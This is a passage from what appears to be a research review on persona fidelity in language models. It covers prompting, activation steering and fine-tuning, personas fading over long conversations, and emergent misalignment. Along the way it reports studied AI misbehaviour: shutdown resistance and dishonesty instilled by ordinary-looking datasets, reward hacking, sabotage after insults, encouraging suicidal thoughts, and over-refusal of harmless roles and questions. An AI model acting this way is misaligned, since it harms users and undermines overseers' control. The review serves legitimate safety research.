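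When given two features, all eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly answered as if they had been given only one. In 75% to 82% of cases, the error for one feature alone matched the error for the pair better than the sum of the two single-feature errors did. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in the small model phi-3. When prompted with personas, it did not reproduce the way opinions go together in the World Values Survey.

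If models often drop a trait, that could explain the older result even if rare combinations aren't especially hard for them. For example, a model that ignores the assigned opinion and writes as a typical liberal will take the assigned side only when that opinion is typical of liberals. Survey noise cannot explain the gap that Liu and colleagues found, because their judge compared each statement with the assigned opinion, not with real people's answers.

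Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, also found little difference. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered survey questions as people with given backstories. With a plain prompt, they were only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points less accurate for unexpected personas than for expected ones. But their accuracy was below 30% in both cases, which left little room for it to fall. On politics and on journalism, all three models had identical scores, which suggests that they gave one fixed answer regardless of the persona.

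Political personas separate rarity from distance more clearly. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models a questionnaire with an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Most of the models lean libertarian-left by default. An authoritarian-right persona differs from that default on both axes, while an authoritarian-left persona differs only on the social axis. If distance is what matters, the authoritarian-right persona should be harder for these models to adopt.

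Yet Debevc and colleagues single out the authoritarian-left persona as a failure. Excluding the smallest model, which showed no consistent views, 74% of the persona's economic answers pointed left, as requested. Only 48% of its social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, where chance would give 50%. The researchers leave open whether the cause is safety training, a lack of such people in the training text, or something else.

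Authoritarian views alone don't seem to be the obstacle. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hardline authoritarian persona with no economic views. All seven moved to the authoritarian side. But the models seldom combined left-wing economic views with socially traditional ones, or right-wing economic views with socially progressive ones, even when prompted to. The two studies used different models and questionnaires, but both suggest that a model can reach two positions separately and still fail to combine them.

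### Why prompting and activation steering seem to disagree

Zeng and colleagues got their largest gains on traits the default persona lacks, while Yi and colleagues found the lowest fidelity in characters whose values the default persona doesn't share. At least three explanations are possible, and they can all be partly true.

The simplest explanation is that the judges score different things. In the steering experiments, a judge scores how strongly one trait appears. In Moral RolePlay, a judge takes off points for everything that doesn't fit the character. A judge of hostility would presumably give Claude's shouting match a high score, but the fidelity judge gave it a poor one. The judges could therefore disagree even if prompting and steering worked the same way.

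The results from Bućan and colleagues show that, even when the method stays the same, the choice of measure affects which personas look easier to produce. On scales from 0 to 100, extreme right-wing economic personas moved the models' answers by 52 points on average, compared with 38 for extreme left-wing ones. But most of the models started on the left, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing targets. The left-wing personas finished closer to their targets, 8 points away compared with 11 for the right-wing ones.

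Social views did not follow this pattern. The authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one (49 points versus 26) and brought them closer to its target (17 points away versus 27), even though the models started on the progressive side. So the choice of measure can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't always make the results fit the distance hypothesis.

Another explanation is that safety training suppresses certain traits, whatever their distance from the default. The sharp fall where characters become selfish fits this explanation well. Safety training can also block harmless characters. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that the model HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against demeaning portrayals.

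Yi and colleagues add that models known for strong safety training, such as the Claude models, do especially badly as villains, but the evidence is thin. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 lower on villains than on paragons, but the gap was almost as large for Grok 4 Fast (0.72) and Qwen3-Max (0.71). Outright refusal is not the main obstacle, at least in politics, where Bućan and colleagues found that models refused only 1.19% of questions even when the prompt allowed refusal.

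Safety training also can't explain why models struggle with harmless characters who know very little. According to Dong and colleagues, models can fail to play a six-year-old or a struggling student because they are pulled back toward articulate, knowledgeable answers. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) likewise reports limits in how well models imitate students who are bad at math. Post-training rewards correct answers even when wrong ones would be harmless. But an explanation that covers everything post-training discourages is close to the distance hypothesis itself.

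The remaining explanation is that faithful portrayal is harder than exaggeration. To make a model more hostile, a vector only has to push every sentence the same way. Maeve has to be charming in one line and threatening in the next, depending on what she wants from Erawan. Exaggerated, emotional and attention-grabbing styles dominate the top of Zeng and colleagues' ranking. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference vector could make a contrarian persona more contrarian, which is also a change in degree.

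Prompting can also produce exaggeration, which may earn a high score on a simple test. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, models produced expected combinations more easily than unexpected ones, but they also exaggerated the group's characteristics more in the expected ones (0.146 against 0.114 on the study's scale). GPT-3.5 took the assigned side most often and wrote the least varied statements. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that nonbinary personas described themselves in less varied ways than male ones, and used more words that set their group apart. A judge who checks only for the expected trait would not notice this lack of variety.

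The villains in Moral RolePlay only partly support this explanation. Some of the easiest to play were openly aggressive, such as the violent and impulsive Francis Begbie in *Trainspotting*, with a penalty of 1.29. But Lilith in *City of Glass*, who is manipulative as well as cruel, was also among the five easiest, with a penalty of 1.89. The hardest, John Beecham in *The Alienist*, is also violent.

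Difficulty of portrayal also doesn't explain by itself why egoists score worse than paragons, since a good character can be as complicated as a bad one. The default persona may explain the gap. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) reports that models often fall back on a default persona for characteristics that neither the prompt nor a stereotype settles. The assistant's manners are easier to notice in a selfish character than in a kind one. Maeve's worst lapse in Claude's version, at 5 points, was to give away the location of a key and ask for almost nothing in return, as a helpful assistant would when asked a question.

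## Do behaviors far from the default break more easily?

Some models never play a villain convincingly, while others start well but slip back into helpfulness a few messages later. Fragility refers to this slipping, and the claim is that it happens sooner when the behavior is far from the model's default.

### Three kinds of failure

A prompted or steered behavior can fail through reversion, collapse or spillover. Suppose a model is playing a cruel king. If it reverts, it starts to offer sympathy and numbered suggestions, as the default assistant would. If it collapses, it repeats the word "throne" for half a page. With spillover, the king stays cruel and makes sense, but the model also changes in a way nobody asked for, such as getting dates wrong or explaining how to poison a rival.

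Researchers can't distinguish these failures using a cruelty score alone. The score falls whether the king turns kind or incoherent, and spillover may not affect it. To detect reversion, researchers ask the model the same questions without the character and check whether the two sets of answers are becoming more alike. To detect spillover, they score traits and skills that the intervention was not meant to change.

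To measure collapse, researchers usually have a judge model score coherence. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judge to give 0 to text that isn't valid English, 50 to rambling, and 100 to an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question and no confusion. More familiar tests can miss a collapse. When Izawa and colleagues steered two small models toward six personas, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than half a percentage point for five of the personas, even at steering strengths where the models' free-form answers were incoherent.

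### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, measured reversion over conversations of 102 rounds, each a user message and a reply. Seven models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the clueless office manager Michael Scott. Half the conversations were interviews, with questions such as where the character grew up. The other half consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

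The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full conversation, and asked their test questions at each point. This let them compare answers to the same question after 0, 50 or 100 rounds.

The models played their characters less well as both kinds of conversation went on. With ordinary requests, a judge's scores for knowledge, style and staying in character were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, the scores were significantly lower only in the last rounds. Even the longest conversations fit within the models' context limits, so the models could still read the character's description when the scores fell.

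The characters mostly gave way to the default persona. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved toward those of the same model with no character. A program also identified combinations of words that distinguished the characters from the default, such as "Magnificent" for the vain hunter Gaston and "As an AI" for the default. Over the conversation, the characters' combinations became rarer and the default's became more common. By the end, the program found 41% fewer combinations that distinguished them. This fits markedness, which predicts that the ordinary option returns as the context for the special one weakens.

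Refusals fit the pattern less well. In interviews, the characters increasingly refused harmless questions, and refused them more often than the default model did. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped a user stage a massacre for a TV show, but refused after 102 rounds.

Playing a character also had side effects. Before the characters began to fade, models playing one complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless requests than the same models without a character. They were also generally worse at following exact instructions, such as using at least four different conjunctions. As the characters faded, compliance with harmful requests fell toward the default level.

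The study cannot establish whether more distant characters faded faster. Its appendix plots the results for each character, but the researchers did not measure each one's distance from the default. They also tested no consultant or teacher to compare with the vampire. HAL would be hard to place because it describes itself as a computer, as the assistant does, but tries to kill its crew. With only eight characters, the correlation between distance and speed of fading would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

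The kind of conversation clearly mattered, even between conversations of equal length in tokens. This fits Bell's suggestion that a style lasts as long as the other party plays along, since an interviewer who asks Lestat about his childhood is treating the model as Lestat. But playing along was not enough to preserve the character fully, because answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise got worse in both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between the two. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

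### An agent called Paul

A persona close to the default can also disappear quickly. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and chatted with its user on Discord. Between chats, the software sent it automated "heartbeat" messages telling it to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user greeted Paul as usual. The agent replied that it had no direct access to Discord and referred to Paul as somebody else.

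A software fault caused the failure. The software added Paul's description to the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the earlier conversation was still there. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had eroded the persona, but the agent never failed in 46 tests in which the system prompt described Paul on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation.

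In a planned experiment, none of 20 sessions failed when Paul's description was present throughout, but 37 of 40 failed when it was present only on the first turn. One heartbeat was enough to cause failures, and 15 caused no more than one did. Fraile Navarro restored the description in 25 sessions, and it worked every time. In 20 of them it returned in time for the user's greeting, and in the other five it returned after the agent had already treated Paul as somebody else.

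The description wasn't always necessary. In 20 sessions that began with a human conversation full of details about Paul instead of a heartbeat, the agent never treated Paul as somebody else. The two setups differed in both who wrote the message and how much it revealed about Paul, so either difference could have kept the persona in place.

Some of the reversion didn't show in ordinary conversation. When the user objected, 13 of the 37 failed sessions went back to normal conversation. But when Fraile Navarro asked agents that had apparently recovered "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the rest answered as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. The original scoring categories, which Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed about some answers, gave nearly the same contrast (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

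Paul was a helpful assistant with a name and a history, presumably much closer to the default than a vampire. His quick disappearance suggests that being close to the default does not keep a persona in place once its instructions are gone. But the software's system prompt remained, and the software's own identity is Claude, so the agent may have been following that prompt rather than falling back on its training alone. The study also covers only one model and has no distant character for comparison.

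Breaks are easier to notice in characters far from the default, which can bias tests of the claim about fragility. If Lestat starts giving numbered tips, a judge will notice immediately, whereas Paul can become Claude without any change of manner. A study that identifies breaks by how replies read could therefore find that distant characters break more often even if all characters break equally often. Asking every character who it is would reduce this bias.

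### Restarts during steering

A model can also return to its usual behavior mid-reply, while an experimenter is still steering it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward unrelated topics with sparse autoencoder features. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question.

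In one case, Llama 3.3 70B, steered toward body positions, began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The new explanation scored 75, though it included a stray reference to a law of optics. Across 4,877 steered replies, the model restarted in 7.4% and improved its answer by doing so in 3.8%. The four smaller models restarted successfully in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials.

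Reading its own off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart need not mean that it detects the steering. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply and let it continue. In this comparison, the unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and the steered model in 2% to 3%. Steering mainly made restarts less successful. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's.

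Another experiment tested why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model. When the researchers set 26 features associated with self-correction to zero, successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not reduce them.

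These restarts are a response to going off topic, and a model can take on a persona while staying on topic. For example, a cruel king can insult the user while explaining probability. The 3.8% figure is therefore not evidence that models resist distant personas more than near ones. Researchers could test this by steering a model toward a consultant and, separately, toward a king until both traits were equally strong, then counting how often replies in each persona broke off and returned to the assistant's manner.

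The closest result for a persona comes from the "evil" vector that Zeng and colleagues transferred to gpt-oss-20b. At the most effective setting, the answers averaged 62 out of 100 for evil, with a standard deviation of 44, so many must have scored near 0 or 100. In some answers, the model began to reason toward harmful content, then changed course in its written reasoning and refused. This is reversion during generation, but it may have happened because OpenAI trained the model to consult safety policies as it reasons. A distant but harmless trait might not trigger the same reversion.

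### Two traits at once

Adding a second vector can disturb a steered behavior without changing the conversation. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward two traits at a time, using all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits. They added both vectors at one layer, each at a strength of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone. They counted a pair as a failure if both traits scored more than 20 points below those best scores.

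| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Both stayed strong | One fell | Both fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| No defaults | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

All 40 failures were among the 120 pairs in which neither trait was a default. One possible explanation is that two vectors are simply too much force. If both have length L and their cosine similarity is c, the length of the combined push is

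‖v₁ + v₂‖ = L√(2 + 2c)

The average similarity was 0.24 in the pairs that failed, 0.13 in those where both traits stayed strong, and −0.02 in those where one fell. If all the vectors are equally long, the combined pushes were about 1.57, 1.50 and 1.40 times as long as a single vector. The push was therefore only about 5% stronger in the failed pairs than in those where both traits stayed strong. The extra strength may have harmed all the pairs, but on this estimate it doesn't explain why the failures were concentrated in one group. If vectors for default traits are shorter than the others, pairs that include one received a weaker push than estimated here.

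The scoring explains more of the pattern. A default trait is already strong without a vector, so it only has to survive the disturbance, and a pair fails only if both traits fall. Counting how often each non-default trait fell is more informative. In pairs with one default, 22 of 48 non-default traits fell (46%). In pairs with no defaults, 45 pairs lost one trait and 40 lost both, so 125 of 240 traits fell (52%). A non-default trait was almost as likely to fall when paired with a default as when paired with another non-default trait. If each trait in the 120 pairs with no defaults had an independent 52% chance of falling, both would fall in about 33 pairs, not far from the 40 observed.

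The result therefore reflects the default traits, which never fell in a mixed pair, more than it reflects the effect of combining traits. This favors the claim about fragility, but only three of the 19 traits were defaults, and all 51 pairs containing a default depend on those three. The comparison is also between traits that need no steering and traits that depend on it entirely. The distance hypothesis also predicts that, among non-default traits, the more distant ones should fall more often.

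It is also unclear how the steering failed. Zeng and colleagues scored the two traits but not the coherence of the text, so the model might have reverted to its default, become incoherent or taken on some other manner. Conflict between opposites can't be the whole explanation, because combining anger and evil also failed. A useful control would steer toward anger and add a random vector of the same length. If anger still fell about half the time, any disturbance of that size would be enough to break it.

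### How much collapse comes from the method

Izawa and colleagues provide a more controlled test of collapse. Adding a persona vector pushes the model toward the persona, and subtracting it is a push of equal length toward neutral answers. In both of their models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, coherence fell sooner and more steeply with pushes toward the persona, for all six personas tested: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who expects to fail at everything. A strong enough push toward neutral answers also damaged the text.

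This directly supports the claim about fragility, with some reservations. The judge's instructions count hallucinations as a sign of confusion, so the hallucinating persona loses points for doing what the researchers asked. The study also doesn't rank the six personas by distance, so it shows a difference between moving away from neutral answers and moving toward them, but not that fragility rises steadily with distance.

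Part of the collapse comes from where researchers add the vector. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a second network that processes each token separately. Both add their results to the same running list of activations. Most researchers add the steering vector to that list too, where it mixes with all the other information there. Izawa and colleagues suspected that this amplifies a lot of information unrelated to the persona.

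They therefore looked for the heads that contribute most to a persona. For each head, they calculated the average difference between its output in persona answers and in neutral ones, then measured how much this contributed to the difference in the whole attention layer's output. Three heads in one layer of Qwen stood out for all six personas, as did three in another layer of Llama. The researchers call these style modulation heads. When they switched off the highest-ranking heads in three of Qwen's layers, persona prompts became much less effective, while coherence and general knowledge held steady.

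Steering only the three heads let the researchers push further before the text broke down, as measured by the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humor in Qwen, the score was 17.8 when they added the vector to the running list at the end of a layer, and 60.7 when they added it only through the three heads. Humor was equally far from the default in both cases, so distance cannot explain the difference. An experimenter who measured only how strongly a model can be steered before its text breaks down might blame a behavior's distance from the default for a limit caused by the steering method.

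The three heads were the best place to steer in 20 of 24 comparisons. Most of the exceptions involved making Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, while adding the vector to the running list just after the attention step scored 56.3. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful answers involve more than style and also depend on other parts of the model. In two larger models, they found such heads spread over several layers, which may make this kind of steering harder.

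A better method also didn't remove the difference between steering away from neutral answers and steering back to them. When the researchers prompted Qwen to be humorous and then steered against humor through the same three heads, they suppressed it completely while keeping the text coherent. Steering toward humor from a neutral prompt reached only 60.7. The results aren't strictly comparable because the starting prompts differ, but they suggest that the method and the direction of steering each account for some of the collapse.

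### How firmly the default is held

The claim that behaviors far from the default break more easily also requires the default persona to be more stable than the alternatives, but the persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured suggests that the default is not very stable. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved so far from the assistant end of the axis that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

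Steering can also loosen the default, as it did when Qwen, prompted to be a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter. Lu and colleagues tested 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or researcher, and found that stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style instead, regardless of the role. This style is spillover, since nobody had asked for it. A near role pushed too hard therefore doesn't necessarily revert to the default, and may turn into a more distant character.

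Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that in long conversations made up of ordinary tasks, answers to general instructions eventually got worse even when the model had no assigned persona. Some of what looks like a fading persona may therefore be a general effect of conversation length, although that wouldn't explain why the personas came to resemble the default.

Practical requests keep a model in its default assistant persona and pull a model playing Lestat back toward it. Personal questions help a model stay in character as Lestat, while emotional ones can draw it out of the assistant persona. The stability of both personas seems to depend heavily on how well the conversation suits them. We can't tell from the two studies which persona is more stable overall, because one tracked positions on an axis for up to 15 turns and the other used judges' scores over 102 rounds.

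Researchers could compare personas fairly by putting the default assistant, a consultant and a cruel king through equally long conversations about code, grief and affairs of state, and measuring how far each moves from its own starting point. If distance from the default causes fragility, the king should move furthest on average. If how the user addresses the persona matters more, the king should stay stable when discussing affairs of state and the assistant when discussing code, and each should drift when the user talks to it as if it were someone else.

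## Changing the persona by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's default persona, whereas a prompt or a steering vector moves the model away from it only while present. If a developer trains a model on enough replies from a cruel king, the model will answer as the king without being prompted to. The king's distance from the new default is then zero, however hard he was to produce. To test the distance hypothesis on fine-tuning, researchers therefore have to measure distance from the default persona the model had before fine-tuning.

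In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt. Before fine-tuning, it accepted none by default and 76.1% when a system prompt told it to accept them. Afterward, it accepted all of them by default and 26.2% when a system prompt told it to refuse. A contrary system prompt therefore changed the model's behavior about as much after fine-tuning as before, although the default was now the opposite.

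Directions in activation space seem to persist through training well enough to be useful for such comparisons. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors taken from a model early in pretraining still steer it after post-training.

### Learning from characters in stories

In *Story Imprinting* (September 2026), researchers trained AI assistants on short stories about humans and tested which characters' habits the assistants picked up. Each dataset in the main experiment had 8,000 stories, half with a helpful, polite character and half with a contrasting one, such as a dismissive character who refuses to help. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the bees and crows swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

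They fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on these stories, then had another model chat with it as an ordinary user and use the trigger after two exchanges. The assistant showed the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. The gap was smaller when the contrasting character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it, with the assistant showing the helper's quirk about 30% of the time and the help-seeker's about 20%.

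Simple word association can't explain this, because both quirks had the same trigger and appeared in the same number of stories. When the researchers used system prompts to make the same trained models dismissive, sarcastic or secretly harmful, the result reversed, and the models mostly showed the quirk of the unhelpful character they resembled. Training had evidently taught them both quirks, and their current persona determined which one appeared.

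Similarity also seems to have a graded effect. In another dataset, the contrasting character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As system prompts gave the assistant more of these features, it generally showed that character's quirk more often and the ordinary helper's less often. This fits the graded version of markedness better than the binary one.

However, these experiments vary the distance between two characters, whereas the distance hypothesis is about the distance between a behavior and the default persona. These distances can be very different. In one dataset of 6,000 stories, 100 showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After fine-tuning on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When the dataset had no such stories, the rate with a rude user was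 0.9%. Sabotage is far from an assistant's default behavior, but 100 examples were enough to instill it because the character was otherwise much like the assistant.

The researchers chose characters that seemed similar to an assistant instead of measuring their similarity, and the characters may also have differed in tone or in their role in the story. One experiment avoids these differences by using stories that are identical except for the name of a university, for instance on a cup or a sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirk of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time and the quirk of the other characters 21.7% of the time. The paper concludes that the model represents the assistant as more like people from elite universities. But the researchers infer this similarity from the transfer, so the result can't also be evidence that similarity predicts transfer. To test that, they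 would have to locate the characters in activation space before training.

### When a trained behavior stays with its prompt

Zhao and colleagues measured distance before training. They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and reward hacking. Reward hacking here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the task. The goblin behavior is based on an incident at OpenAI, where training rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and the metaphors spread to the chatbot's other personas.

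For each behavior, they trained separate copies of each model under 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured each prompt's distance from the default by running 10,000 web texts through the untrained model with and without the prompt, and comparing the average activations. After training, they calculated how narrowly the behavior had generalized:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

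If a model mentions goblins in 90% of replies under its training prompt and in 20% under the other prompts, the narrowness is 70 points. Training prompts further from the default persona produced narrower behavior. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers also changed the distance directly by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.022 to 0.001. When they then trained new behaviors under that prompt, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Training the model to answer under the playful prompt as other characters would, such as an angel, reduced both distance and narrowness by less. These results make it more likely that distance affects narrowness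 and is not just correlated with it.

These results support a version of the claim about fragility, since a behavior learned under a distant persona tends to disappear when that persona's prompt is removed. But the distance here is between the prompted persona and the default, and doesn't depend on the behavior itself. A model can learn to mention goblins permanently or only under a particular prompt, depending on which persona it was playing when it learned to do so.

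### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also cause broad, unintended changes. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, by accident in 2025, in the models that turned harmful after learning to write insecure code. Edward Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. This appears at first to contradict the distance hypothesis, because malice is about as far from the default as a behavior can be, yet it emerges without direct training.

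The spread does follow some rules. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and tested them on others. The rates inside and outside the training subject fell roughly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. It turns 16% into −1, 50% into 0 and 84% into 1, and like log odds, it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6 for medicine and home repairs. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of questions about repairs, and a model that gives them to 84% of medical questions would give them to 34% of questions about repairs.

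For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted the results across different models, learning rates and lengths of training. When the researchers predicted the results of a model they had left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Sycophancy appeared at similar rates inside and outside the training subject, whereas unsafe advice spread less. This fits the idea that behaviors nearer the default spread more easily, since sycophancy exaggerates an assistant's usual agreeableness, but two behaviors are too few to establish it. The slope for unsafe advice also depended on which layers the researchers trained. For spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

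*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that distance predicts where misalignment appears, but this was distance from the training data, not from the default persona. The researchers took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Using the model before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data got the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models without fine-tuning. The correlations would be lower for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts.

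They argue that emergent misalignment does not come from adopting an evil persona, because models prompted to be evil showed no such pattern on average. But the correlation for prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's was as strong as it was after fine-tuning. A model could also adopt an evil persona more readily in situations that resemble its training, much as the assistants trained on stories showed different quirks under different prompts.

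A single misalignment score may hide which behaviors changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight harmful behaviors separately and finds that these changes can differ markedly between models with similar overall rates.

### Predicting a shift before training

The researchers who introduced persona vectors in 2025 also used them to predict what a dataset would do to a model. They had the untrained model answer the prompts in the dataset, then compared its own answers with the dataset's answers along a persona vector v:

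projection difference = (1/N) Σ (h(dataset) − h(own)) · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the average activation for an answer and N is the number of prompts. If the dataset's answers average 5 along the "evil" vector and the model's own answers average 2, the difference is 3. This difference is a distance from the default persona along one trait.

The difference predicted fairly well how evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination models became after fine-tuning. This held even for datasets without openly evil text, such as one of wrong answers to math problems. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, training on the samples with the highest differences strengthened the trait more than training on random samples, and the samples with the lowest differences usually had the opposite effect. This remained true after another model removed the samples that openly showed the trait.

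More distant data thus moved the models further. This isn't clear evidence against the claim about force, because distant data also pushes harder, just as a longer steering vector does. A fair test would count how many examples it takes to bring a near trait and a distant one to the same level. When the researchers added the "evil" vector to the activations during training, the vector supplied some of the push. The weights then didn't have to change as much to fit the data, and the finished model was less evil once the researchers removed the vector.

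One vector may not detect every harmful dataset. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This raised the second model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. These directions came from fine-tuned models, so the experiment doesn't directly test persona vectors, but it suggests that harmful datasets don't all push a model in the same direction.

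Reading the data is not a reliable alternative. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. The search found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviors, including encouraging drunk driving, resisting shutdown and acting as if it were the 19th century. Most had about 150 examples. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The search used a single small model, but 72% of the datasets also had their effect on all five other models tested.

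Machine learning researchers read a sample of these datasets and tried to name a behavior that the data produced. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right in 86%, often by answering "resisting shutdown", which was a side effect of two-thirds of the sampled datasets. It named the behavior that the search had targeted in only 57% of trials.

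The study shows that a little ordinary-looking data can produce behavior far from the default, but it doesn't show that this is easy. The search discarded datasets that didn't work, many of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training. This can also happen by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset about business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect Anthropic discovered after release.

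### How long trained personas last

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared trained personas with prompted and steered ones. They gave three small models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. They then added instructions meant to break the character, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to its "real identity", and tested whether a classifier could identify the persona from each reply.

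Prompted personas broke most easily, and the models often reverted to the ordinary assistant. Steered personas held up well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Trained personas were the most robust on average. The trained models also stayed in character when the conversation began with a reply from the original assistant and the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 score on this test was between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 means no missed or false identifications.

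The instructions don't challenge every method equally. An appeal to the model's real identity conflicts with a character prompt, but a trained model may treat the trained character as its real identity. The test is therefore good evidence that training moved the default, but weaker evidence that a trained persona withstands more pressure. The main results are also averages over all 11 personas, so they don't show whether the malicious persona was less stable than the loving one.

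Further training tests a persona's stability more severely than a contrary instruction does. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned model's apparent return to a more stable default depended largely on the safe training answers being much longer than the risky ones. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and then to resist the second round of risky training. When the researchers made the answer lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky data could misalign the model again.

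Traits can also pass from one model to the next through training data. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave a model a trait, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers, and repeated the process. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, even a mystical persona that calls itself "the Flame" lasted at least 20 generations, so a trait far from the default doesn't necessarily fade. Because each generation started as a fresh copy, this shows that the data can preserve a persona, but doesn't show whether the persona would survive training on something else. When the researchers instead kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, some traits grew stronger with each round.

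If trained models do revert, they may not revert to the assistant persona. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ji and colleagues, who argue that models tend to return toward what they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. The default persona comes largely from later training, so the same tendency could weaken it too.

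## Steering toward and away from safety dispositions

If a model tends to return to its default persona, it might seem hard to misuse. The argument for this has four steps:

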